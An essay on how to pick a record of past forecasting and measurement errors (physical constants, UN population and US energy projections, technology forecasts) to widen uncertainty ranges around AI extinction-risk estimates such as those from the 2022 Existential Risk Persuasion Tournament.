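# Choosing a past error record to correct estimates of unprecedented AI risks

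## What an error record is and why AI risk estimates must borrow one

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organisation that studies how well people predict, ran a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. Between June and October, 169 participants put probabilities on disasters that could kill a large part of humanity or all of it. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier contests. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the organisers counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. The median answer among the specialists in AI was 3%. Among the superforecasters it was 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Hadshar, writing with FRI, gives the medians for this outcome and a milder one:

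| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humans within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Anyone who wants to act on such numbers has to decide how far to trust them. Forecasters of weather, population and the economy standardly do this by checking how wrong earlier forecasts were and assuming that new ones will be wrong by about as much. Extinction caused by AI has never happened, so nobody can compare past estimates of it with outcomes in this way, and an analyst who wants to correct an AI risk estimate must borrow a record of past errors from another subject. The candidates include measurements in physics, forecasts of population and technology, predictions of AI progress,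 geopolitical forecasts and estimates of rare disasters. The size of past errors differs among these subjects, so the corrected AI estimate depends on which one the analyst picks.

The XPT figures could use a check, partly because the medians don't show how widely the answers varied. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the individual answers to yearly risks and found that the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th, even after he excluded seven people who put the risk at exactly zero.

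*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants argued for four months, with money on offer for persuasive arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The wording of a question can also greatly affect the estimates. In an accompanying survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee, commenting under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to it.

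Waiting will not settle the matter either. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, points out that humanity's survival to 2100 would be little evidence of whether 3% or 0.4% was the better answer. Someone who now thinks the two XPT medians equally likely to be right, and who lives to see 2100, should by then favour the lower one with 50.7% confidence. FRI knew about the problem, and for dates after 2030 it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, which it calls reciprocal scoring, gives a result without a wait of decades. But a good score shows that a participant understands the other participants, and there is little evidence so far on whether such people also forecast the distant future more accurately.

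### Stated ranges and normalised errors

When the true value later becomes known, checking an estimate is fairly mechanical. An estimator gives a *stated range*: a low value, a high value and a claimed probability that the true value lies between them. Physicists usually give a central value and a standard deviation, which conveys the same information. If the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the range within 1.96 standard deviations of the central value has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

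The XPT quartiles describe disagreement among people who each gave a single probability, so they are not a stated range in this sense. A group could agree perfectly and still be badly wrong. A single answer of 3% has no width to correct, so before applying a record of past errors, an analyst must either get a range from the estimator (such as "between 0.3% and 30%") or go back to the quantities behind the answer, such as the year in which some capability arrives.

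Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, uses the mass of the electron to show how a stated range can fail. The recommended value in 1961 was 0.510976 MeV/c² (a unit of particle mass), with a claimed standard deviation of 0.000007. By 1990 physicists had a far more precise value, 0.51099906. The 1961 value was off by about 0.000023, or 3.3 times its claimed standard deviation. If errors followed a normal distribution, an error that large would occur about once in a thousand estimates.

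The figure of 3.3 is a *normalised error*, the distance between the old estimate and the later value divided by the standard deviation that the estimator had claimed. Dividing removes the units, so electron masses and national populations can be put on one scale. Analysts need this common scale to apply an error record from one subject to another. A normalised error can be large because the estimate was far off, or because the estimate was quite good but the claimed uncertainty was far too small, and the number alone doesn't show which.

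Even a sound method will produce a few bad misses, so how often it misses matters more than any single miss. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A well-calibrated estimator's 95% ranges contain the true value about 95 times in 100. *Overconfidence* means ranges too narrow, or probabilities too extreme, for the outcomes that follow. To detect either one, an analyst needs an *error record*, a collection of past estimates, each paired with the outcome or with a better value found later.

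### Shlyakhter's procedure

Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard who worked on risk analysis, wanted to turn such records into a routine correction. In his procedure, the analyst first collects old estimates that came with a stated uncertainty and pairs each with a later value accurate enough to treat as true. For physical measurements, he required the later value to be at least four times as precise as the old one. The analyst then calculates the normalised errors and plots how often they exceed one claimed standard deviation, two, three and so on. Finally, the analyst widens the new estimate's range so that, if its errors are like those in the record, it will contain the true value as often as stated.

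Forecasts require an extra assumption, because forecasters tend to publish low, middle and high figures without saying how likely the truth is to fall between the low and the high. Shlyakhter assumed a 68% chance, which makes half the distance from low to high the claimed standard deviation. This assumption is lenient, because a forecaster who meant the range to have a greater chance of containing the truth was even more overconfident than the calculation shows.

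He summed up each record in a single number, *u*. Suppose that an estimator's central values are not skewed to one side, but that the true standard deviation is some multiple of the claimed one, and that the multiple varies from one estimate to the next. It might be 1 for an estimate whose claimed uncertainty was correct, and 2 or 5 for others. The number *u* measures how far these multiples spread out above 1. At *u* = 0, all the claimed uncertainties were correct and the errors follow the normal curve. As *u* grows, large errors become more common, and the chance of an error falls off with its size much more slowly than under the normal curve.

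A 95% range has to reach 1.96 claimed standard deviations either side of the central value at u = 0, and 3.8 at u = 1. For values of u from 1 upwards, and for errors of three claimed standard deviations or more, Shlyakhter offers a shortcut:

chance of an error larger than x claimed standard deviations ≈ exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6))

With u = 1 and x = 4, the formula gives about 4.6%. The normal curve gives about 0.006%.

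The corrected range depends on which error record is used. For an estimate of 100 with a stated 95% range of 80 to 120, a record with u = 1, roughly what Shlyakhter found for physical measurements, widens the range to about 61 to 139. A record with u = 3, roughly what he found for population and energy forecasts, widens it to about 17 to 183, because the shortcut formula puts the edge of the 95% range at 8.1 claimed standard deviations from the estimate.

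Risks can span several powers of ten, so it makes more sense to measure errors in their estimates on a logarithmic scale. Shlyakhter did this in a worked example on the cancer risk to children who swallow soil containing benzene. On this scale, the analyst widens the range by multiplying and dividing the central estimate by a larger factor, rather than adding and subtracting a larger amount, so the low end cannot drop below zero. The high end can still exceed 100%, and Shlyakhter conceded that the analyst may have to cut off the long tails to avoid absurd conclusions.

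The factor u can only widen a range. Shlyakhter assumed that the true uncertainty is never smaller than the claimed one, on the grounds that experts are mostly overconfident, so even a record of overcautious estimators would not narrow the range. u also does not shift the range up or down. If past estimators in some subject nearly always guessed too low, the correction should include an upward shift as well as a wider range, and an analyst would have to estimate that shift separately from the record.

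### Borrowing a record

All of this assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which is reasonable when the same office has made the same kind of forecast for decades. Analysts seldom have such a record, and Shlyakhter wrote that "only partially relevant historical databases are usually available". He advised taking u from the record that most closely resembles the current estimate. He did not explain how to measure that resemblance, which is most of the problem for AI risk.

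The companion chapter *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994) borrowed an error record to correct a model's estimate of the chance that sea level would rise more than 150 centimetres by 2050. With no known record of errors in sea-level predictions, it used u = 1 from physical measurements and called this a lower estimate of the hidden uncertainty. The correction raised the chance about 3,400 times, from about five in a million to 1.8%, and the chapter argued that policy should rest on the corrected figure. That figure assumes that people who model ice sheets misjudge their uncertainty at least as badly as people who measure particles, which the chapter had no way to test. Correcting an AI risk estimate with a borrowed record requires the same kind of assumption.

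### Error records and event records

By contrast, an *event record* is a collection of past events of one kind, which shows how often they happen. A car insurer, for example, sets prices using the number of accidents that drivers of a certain age had last year in a certain city. In choosing which drivers to count, the insurer chooses a *reference class*, the group of past cases that an analyst treats as similar to the case at hand. Event records exist for some very large disasters too. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that centuries of data on natural plagues gave XPT participants a base rate of about 25% per century to start from, which they could adjust for improvements in medicine.

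An error record shows how much to distrust a probability or range that somebody has already stated, whereas an event record supplies a probability where there was none. People easily confuse the two because both involve looking at the past before trusting a detailed argument about the future, and both are called the "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo complains that other methods, including bias correction, too often inherit the good reputation of reference class forecasting, which uses event records, without justification. The two kinds of record also require different evidence. Data on animal extinctions might help estimate how often species die out, but they don't show whether people who study AI state their ranges too narrowly.

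AI-caused extinction has no event record, but the people who estimate its risk have also made other forecasts, some of which can now be checked. When FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, outcomes were known for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, on subjects ranging from AI benchmarks to carbon capture. These outcomes give us an error record for the same people who produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates. But the record covers only short-run questions, and the correlations between accuracy on them and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, so we can't use it to decide which group to believe about 2100. We might still use it to judge how much wider everybody's ranges should be. That would in a sense still be borrowing, because it assumes that errors over two or three years are a fair guide to errors over eight decades.

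There is no agreement on which record to use. Shlyakhter used measurements for models in the natural sciences and population and energy forecasts for social quantities, and a forecast of AI catastrophe involves some of both. Several XPT teams used past predictions about AI but drew opposite conclusions. According to Hadshar, some cited the poor record of forecasts of advanced AI as a reason for a lower estimate, while others cited recent progress that was faster than predicted as a reason for a higher one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has argued that even singular events like the collapse of the Soviet Union belong to usable comparison classes, which lends some support to using the geopolitical record. In the paper he wrote with Karger and colleagues, he also concedes that there are limits to what skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. Narayanan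 and Kapoor go further and argue that nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction from AI to support a numerical estimate.

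## The case for errors in physical measurements

Physical measurements provide the cleanest error record of the candidates. Physicists report a numerical uncertainty for nearly everything they publish, so nobody has to guess what an old range meant, as Shlyakhter did with forecasts. Later instruments often measure the true value precisely enough to calculate how far off the old estimate was. There are thousands of such cases.

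The case for using physicists' error record, though their subject has nothing to do with AI, is that they judge uncertainty under about the best conditions of any profession. If they still claim too much precision, people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe probably do too, and by at least as much. On this argument, the correction based on the physics record is a minimum, which other evidence might raise but should not lower.

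### The early records

Youden wrote in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had estimated. A laboratory's repeated readings reveal only its random error, which averages out as readings accumulate. A *systematic error*, such as unnoticed thermal expansion in a measuring rod, pushes every reading the same way, and more readings with the same rod won't expose it. The experimenter has to judge how large such errors might be, and Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, stress that this judgement is unavoidably subjective. The physics record is therefore more relevant to AI than it first looks, because a stated uncertainty in physics is partly an expert's opinion.

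Henrion and Fischhoff reviewed historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. They introduced the *surprise index*, the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 claimed standard deviations from the old result. If the old uncertainties were right and the errors followed the normal curve, the index would be 2%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) reports an index between about 10% and 40% for physical measurements.

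Shlyakhter extended the work to three data sets from nuclear and particle physics. They contained 79 pairs of old and new values for the masses and lifetimes of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of excited nuclei, and 76 for neutron scattering lengths, which describe how strongly nuclei deflect neutrons. The old value was off by more than two claimed standard deviations in 15 to 30% of cases, compared with the 5% a normal distribution predicts. It was off by more than four in about 5% of cases, about 700 times the predicted share. A u of about 1 fitted the data best, even after he excluded errors of more than ten standard deviations.

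Shlyakhter also wanted to know whether routine measurements outside the physics laboratory go wrong in the same way, which is hard to check because analysts rarely measure the same environmental sample twice. The US government's uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, closed in 1989 and left uranium in the surrounding soil. In a legal dispute, lawyers asked for new measurements to establish whether the original ones were credible. Shlyakhter compared about 200 pairs of original and new measurements, covering three uranium isotopes, and found a distribution of errors much like the one in nuclear physics. *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors* explains that the original analysts had overlooked, among other things, the uncertainty in how much uranium their chemical procedure leached out of the soil.

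The Fernald data are weaker evidence than the physics sets. Shlyakhter divided the differences by the old uncertainty alone, and he doesn't report how precise the new measurements were. If the new measurements were only as precise as the old ones, and both sets of uncertainties were correct, about 16% of the pairs would still differ by more than two of the old standard deviations. That could account for much of the excess at two standard deviations, but not at four, where the same calculation gives 0.5%. The Fernald data also extend the pattern only to another kind of measurement, which is still quite different from a forecast.

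### Bailey's 41,000 measurements

A few hundred pairs, mostly from one branch of physics, would be weak evidence for a general rule. In *Not Normal*, the physicist Bailey (2016) assembled about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured independently at least five times. The measurements came from particle and nuclear physics, medical trials reviewed by the Cochrane collaboration, and comparisons in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample. He added 320 measurements of seven fundamental constants.

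Bailey compared measurements of the same quantity with each other rather than with a modern value, so he didn't have to decide which value was true. For every pair, he divided the difference by the two uncertainties combined. He included results that scientists later retracted or amended, reasoning that they were the best available at the time.

| Data | Pairs differing by more than 2 combined uncertainties | By more than 5 | Limit containing 95% of differences | Fitted ν |
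|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 | infinite |

Particle physicists' threshold for announcing a discovery is five standard deviations, because chance alone should almost never produce so large a deviation. In medicine and particle physics, disagreements of that size occurred tens of thousands of times more often than they would under a normal distribution, and in the interlaboratory comparisons they occurred about 200,000 times more often.

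The last column describes the curve that fitted best, a *Student-t distribution*. It has a central hump like the normal curve, but the chance of a large error falls only as a power of its size. The parameter ν sets that power. At infinite ν the curve is normal, and as ν falls, large errors become more common. At ν = 1 it becomes the *Cauchy distribution*, whose tails are so heavy that averaging more measurements doesn't narrow the error at all. For most of Bailey's data, the fitted ν is close to 1.

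Medical researchers judge the size of their errors about as well as physicists do, even though physicists' uncertainties are smaller relative to the quantity measured and, in particle and nuclear physics, halve about every 15 years. This supports borrowing the error record from physical measurements, because the same pattern holds in a field that studies people, whose bodies and reports of symptoms vary.

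Bailey's figures also agree with Shlyakhter's over the middle of the range. At u = 1, a 95% range must extend to 3.8 claimed standard deviations, and Bailey's limits are 3.7 for particle physics, 4.0 for nuclear physics and 3.5 for medicine. The figures disagree farther out. At u = 1, Shlyakhter's shortcut gives about a 0.05% chance of an error beyond ten standard deviations, but 0.9% of Bailey's nuclear pairs differ by that much. Bailey notes that the earlier studies had all excluded some measurements. The disagreement matters a lot for risk estimates because decisions often depend on the far end of the range.

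Bailey also estimated the width of the central hump for single measurements. In physics it was about 0.7 to 0.9 of what the scientists had claimed, so they were if anything slightly cautious about ordinary errors. But they didn't allow enough for rare, large ones. In 1996 a German national laboratory reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that differed from the accepted one by 50 standard deviations, and it took eight years to trace this to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component. A correction modelled on this record would barely change a 50% range but would greatly widen a 99% range.

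### Why physics might set a minimum

Shlyakhter came close to making the minimum-correction argument when he applied u = 1 to climate models. The normal curve gave a small chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 5 °C. The corrected curve gave the same chance of warming by more than 10 °C. He thought policy should start from the corrected curve, and that anyone who preferred a more optimistic one should have to justify it.

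Bailey's explanation of heavy tails gives a reason to expect them in estimates of AI risk too. Scientists look for hidden errors by changing conditions, such as the instrument, season or method of analysis, and seeing whether the answer moves. They usually find and fix large errors, but some survive, and how many depends on the number of independent checks. In Bailey's model, each additional check raises ν by one, which makes the tails lighter. The low values of ν he found suggest that even good laboratories manage only a few truly independent checks, because the people, equipment and theory stay largely the same. Somebody estimating the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 has hardly any such checks, so if the model carries over, the tails should be at least as heavy as those in physical measurements.

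Whether the error record for physical measurements applies to AI risk estimates depends on why physicists are overconfident, and the sources differ on that. Henrion and Fischhoff noted the similarity to overconfidence in psychological experiments, and Shlyakhter suspected that common habits of thought lie behind all his data sets. If so, AI experts presumably share them. Bailey's explanation is closer to engineering failure. He points out that measurements are also the work of complicated systems of people and equipment, and that power cuts, software errors and spacecraft failures have heavy tails similar to those of measurement errors. At the US standards laboratory, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of nuclear half-lives, but a forecast of AI catastrophe can't go wrong in quite that way.

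Professional custom may also explain some of the overconfidence. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) describes contrasting views on whether stated uncertainties should favour safety or precision. A narrow uncertainty that turns out wrong can be useful because it exposes an error that a wider one would have hidden. *Why outliers are good for science* (Bailey, 2018) suggests that outliers may be a sign of healthy progress. Someone who estimates a risk for policymakers has less reason to favour precision and might well choose a wider range.

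Experiments on judgement without instruments avoid the question of mechanism. Alpert and Raiffa collected ranges that should have contained the truth half the time. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a passage reporting that twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that 20 to 45% of true values typically fall outside 98% ranges, compared with 10 to 40% in the equivalent test on physical measurements. People relying on judgement alone therefore seem to do no better than physicists, and perhaps a little worse, which is roughly the premise of the minimum-correction argument.

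### Objections

The danger from AI depends on what companies and governments do over decades, whereas a physical constant such as the electron's mass stays the same. This is the most obvious objection to using errors in physical measurements, but a changing quantity adds new sources of error to the ones physicists already face. Shlyakhter's population and energy forecasts, where the quantity did change, gave a higher u than the physical measurements did.

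This reply is incomplete, because a harder problem produces larger normalised errors only if the estimator fails to widen the range to match. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe between 0.01% and 50% has claimed very little and is unlikely to turn out overconfident. Bailey's data on nuclear lifetimes partly support this. Where scientists claimed an uncertainty below 0.5% of the value, ordinary disagreements were nearly twice as large, relative to the claimed uncertainty, as where they claimed less precision. But across whole fields he found the opposite, with heavier tails where relative uncertainties were larger, so giving a wide range doesn't seem to be enough to prevent overconfidence.

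Another difference is that physicists can check a measurement by repeating it, which is impossible for an estimate of AI risk over a century. This is a reason to expect worse calibration from AI risk estimators, since physicists find their mistakes through repetition. It also limits what the argument can prove, because the minimum correction will remain an inference from errors in other fields.

The record itself may be distorted if measurers drift towards earlier published values. Henrion and Fischhoff plotted measurements of the speed of light by year and found that they clustered around one value for a long time and then jumped to another, often many error bars away. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how Einstein and de Haas expected a certain property of the electron to equal 1 and measured 1.02, although the correct value is roughly 2. The American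 physicist Barnett had found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

Drift of this kind makes measurements agree with one another more than they should, so the claimed uncertainties look better than they are. Jeng describes a case where it apparently hid the overconfidence altogether. Of the quantities Henrion and Fischhoff examined, only one had uncertainties that did not look too small. It was a ratio of two electrical standards that experimenters knew should equal one, and the results bunched so tightly around that value that the odds against such close agreement were 200 to 1. Bailey therefore treats historical agreement as giving only a lower bound on the tails.

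His interlaboratory comparisons suggest how much error the drift may hide. The laboratories in them know neither the expected answer nor one another's results, and their 95% limit of 9.0 corresponds, by Shlyakhter's shortcut, to a u of about 3.4. These laboratories differ from particle physicists in other ways, so drift may not explain the whole gap. But if the objection changes the minimum at all, it raises it.

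### Could trained forecasters do better than physicists?

The strongest objection to the minimum-correction argument is that some professions are already well calibrated. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters, whose probabilities of rain closely match how often it rains. Forecasters predict many similar events and learn the outcomes quickly. Physicians estimating their patients' chances of survival also did reasonably well, although they don't routinely put numbers on those chances. Financial analysts substantially overestimated the growth of company earnings, even though they get plenty of feedback.

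Physicists have become better at estimating their uncertainty in some areas. Before about 2000, astronomers badly understated their uncertainty about the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe expands. *Hubble tensions* (2022) explains that they usually estimated their errors without comparing independent methods, and usually ignored systematic errors. Around 2000 they began to measure distances in several independent ways and to state conservative allowances for the remaining errors. Uncertainty estimates for Newton's gravitational constant have not improved in the same way. Most laboratories' stated uncertainties still fail to cover the spread of results, according to *Bayesian model selection* (2021). Excluding measurements from before 2000 also did not lighten the tails in most of Bailey's data.

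So the physics record can't be a strict minimum for everyone. It works better as a default, with exceptions for estimators who can show they are well calibrated on similar questions. The XPT's superforecasters have the best claim to an exception, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and they get no feedback on estimates for 2100.

Bailey's results for the leading national laboratories give a reason to doubt that good calibration on one kind of measurement carries over to another. Six of these laboratories shared methods and regularly compared results when measuring physical standards such as mass and length, and their errors had some of the lightest tails in his study, with ν at about 10. For the same laboratories' measurements of chemical quantities, such as the mercury in salmon, ν was back to about 2.

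## The case for errors in technology, energy and population forecasts

The main argument for correcting AI risk estimates with past errors in technology, energy and population forecasts is that these forecasts face similar uncertainties. Unlike a physical constant, the danger from AI depends on how a technology develops and how people respond to it. Similar developments determine a country's population in twelve years or the price it will pay for natural gas, and a war, an invention or a new law can make either forecast wrong soon after it appears. The record of these forecasts is also worse, with a value of 3 or more on Shlyakhter's measure of overconfidence, u, compared with about 1 for physical measurements.

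The forecasters who produced the population and energy figures were also well placed to judge their own uncertainty. They worked for large official bodies, had long runs of data, and made the same kind of forecast repeatedly. Nobody who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has any of these advantages, so a u of 3 looks like a more realistic starting point than 1.

### Population and energy projections

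In 1973 the United Nations made low, medium and high projections of the 1985 population for each of 164 countries. Shlyakhter compared them with the 1985 figures, treating each span from low to high as a 68% range. Suppose the UN had projected 10 million people for some country, with a low of 9.5 million and a high of 10.5 million. The claimed standard deviation would be half a million, so an actual population of 12 million would be an error of four standard deviations. Across the 114 countries he kept in the analysis, a u of about 3 fitted best.

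He found much the same in the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the US government's yearly energy projections. He took the projections for 1990 from the 1983, 1985 and 1987 editions, and u was 3.4. The errors were somewhat smaller in the 1987 edition than in the 1983 one, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so large misses relative to the range were about as common in three-year projections as in seven-year ones. Projections for whole sectors of the economy were no more reliable than the rest, although one might expect errors to cancel at that level.

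The similarity across the three editions suggests that forecasters misjudge their uncertainty by about the same factor however far ahead they look. This gives some reason to apply the record to longer forecasts, though seven years is a small part of the time until 2100.

Shlyakhter and Kammen (1992), in *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development*, had earlier found a u of only about 1 for forecasts of American energy demand in 2000. They used 69 forecasts by environmentalists, power companies and government agencies, which ran from about 50 to almost 200 quads (a quad is roughly 10¹⁸ joules). For the claimed uncertainty, they took the spread among forecasts from the same period rather than any one forecaster's range. This suggests that disagreement among rival forecasters is a better guide to uncertainty than a single forecaster's own range. The result is weak, though, because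 they were writing eight years before 2000 and had to use the average of eight forecasts from 1990 in place of actual demand.

### The countries left out

Shlyakhter excluded every error of ten or more claimed standard deviations. For physical measurements, this was meant to remove old results that contained a major mistake, and changing the cut-off made little difference. In the population data, the same rule removed 50 of the 164 countries.

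Fifty of the 164 countries had errors beyond ten standard deviations, which is far too many to treat as stray mistakes. The UN would have had to make its ranges ten times as wide just to include the actual population of 70% of the countries. A curve with u = 3 describes the other 114 countries well, but it would put only about 2.5% of errors, or four countries out of 164, beyond ten standard deviations. For Shlyakhter's shortcut formula to give 50 countries, u would have to be about 11. A 95% range would then reach about 25 claimed standard deviations either side of the estimate, compared with 8 when u = 3.

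Shlyakhter and Kammen give three causes for the extreme errors: unforeseen migration, often by war refugees moving between small countries; doubtful censuses; and governments that misreported their populations for political reasons. If a census is wrong or a government lies, the "true" value is unreliable and an analyst has good reason to drop the country. But a forecaster's range ought to allow for wars that cause mass migration, and anyone borrowing this record to correct an estimate of catastrophe is mainly interested in such events. Shlyakhter and Kammen don't say how many of the extreme errors had each cause, so the right value of u for the UN projections lies somewhere between 3 and 11.

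The 68% assumption affects u less than one might expect. Shlyakhter and Kammen had assumed that the UN's ranges had only a 50% chance of containing the truth. This makes the claimed standard deviation about one and a half times as large, and every normalised error correspondingly smaller, but they still got a u of about 3. One likely reason is that the smaller errors brought countries with worse projections under the cut-off. Shlyakhter and Kammen kept 133 countries and dropped 31, some of which had errors of more than 300 standard deviations.

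### Whether past energy errors predict later ones

Shlyakhter measured the overconfidence but did not test whether correcting for it improves later forecasts. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, ran that test on the editions of the *Annual Energy Outlook* from 2003 to 2014, except 2009. They followed 18 quantities, such as oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. For each one, they built a range from the errors of earlier editions and checked it against outcomes they had not used to build it.

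The *Outlook* gives a main projection and several alternative scenarios, such as higher oil prices or faster economic growth. On average, the range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of the actual values. If forecasters had meant those ranges to have a 68% chance of containing the actual value, a u of 3 would still have put about 30% of outcomes inside them. A share of 14% requires a u of about 11, the same as for the UN projections with every country included. The match is probably a coincidence, but neither record supports a u as low as 3 when the worst errors are included.

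A normal curve centred on the main projection, with its width set by past errors, did significantly better than the scenarios for all 18 quantities. This is good evidence that an error record can improve a forecast. However, Kaack and colleagues corrected the energy forecasters using their own record, whereas an analyst of AI risk would have to apply that record to different people and a different subject. Kaack and colleagues also had at most 11 test cases for each number of years ahead, too few to show whether a normal curve allows enough for rare, extreme errors, and they warn that it might not.

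Kaack and colleagues also tried shifting each projection by the typical past error, moving it down if the forecasters had usually guessed too high. This made the projection worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. For example, the forecasters overestimated coal prices for many years and then underestimated them for many years, so a shift based on the first period would have moved later forecasts the wrong way. Past errors were useful for estimating the size of future errors, but mostly not their direction. If the direction of past errors is a poor guide even within one office, there is little reason to use it to correct forecasts on another subject.

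A more basic objection to both energy studies is that the government never assigned probabilities to its scenarios. Most of the scenarios change only one or two assumptions, which produces a narrow spread, and the government's analysts may have known that the true value could fall outside it. If so, part of the high u reflects how readers misuse scenarios, and it would be unfair to apply that u to people who state probabilities, as participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did.

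### Experts who did state probabilities

Studies of technology costs avoid this objection, because researchers asked the experts for probability ranges. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and the rest from simple models, which assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage either every year (Moore's law) or every time total production doubles (Wright's law).

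The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' to contain the 2019 cost, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre involved in the work. The models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. In forecasts for 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the wider literature, too, experts' technology forecasts are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside the stated range. So asking for explicit probabilities does not eliminate overconfidence, although these results don't give a value of u to compare with Shlyakhter's.

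AI risk analysts also can't simply switch from experts to models, because cost models need a history of prices or production and depend on assumptions of their own. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible models gave materially different projections even with the same rate of learning. A compromise is to ask experts only about things they can judge well. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much they needed customising, then used data on other technologies to convert the answers into costs. For solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The method works because there is data from many technologies on how complexity relates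 to cost, but nobody has data on how the features of an AI system relate to catastrophe.

Meng and colleagues also found that every method, whether it used experts or models, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. They think the likely cause was that policy, markets and social pressure changed the structure of the energy sector. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many recent projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. Someone who used this record for AI might therefore want to assume faster progress as well as a wider range.

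### Hit rates without stated confidence

Forecasts of inventions seem closer to the AI case than forecasts of energy costs or population, which are easy to count but not much like the arrival of a powerful new technology. Reviewers have scored hundreds of invention forecasts. The best-documented example comes from the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list, and they judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. They gave high marks to the forecast that businesses would use computers widely, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

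Luke Muehlhauser looked for more reviews of this kind on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Besides Albright's, he found studies by Fye and colleagues (2013) and by Kott and Perconti (2018), and he commissioned a follow-up to the Fye study, which Mullins completed in 2018. In the end he learned little from any of them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives seven reasons:

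1. Many forecasts are too vague to score. A forecast from 1964 promised "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean a single universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones.
2. Precise forecasts can be hard to check. A forecast from 1980 put the number of cities with over a million people at 400 by 2000, but the reviewers' two sources gave no figures for exactly that year.
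3. Forecasters seldom put a number on their confidence. At best they use words like "likely", which mean very different things to different people.
4. Reviewers usually have no baseline, such as a simple trend line or a poll from the time, to show how hard the questions were.
5. The forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check.
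6. Very few studies can show why some forecasts turned out better than others, because they didn't compare methods in a controlled way.
7. Old forecasts may differ too much, in subject and in method, from the ones that a reader now wants to judge.

The missing confidence figures are the biggest problem for anyone who wants to correct an AI risk estimate. A forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated if he claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if he claimed 90%. Without a claimed uncertainty, an analyst can't calculate a normalised error, let alone u, and so can't work out from a hit rate alone how much to widen a range.

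Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it a great likelihood of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers that Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95% of the list to come true, or may have meant only that most items had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90% each. He favours the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations with odds as high as 83%, so the items on the main list presumably had to be likelier than that. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading, and extremely overconfident on the first.

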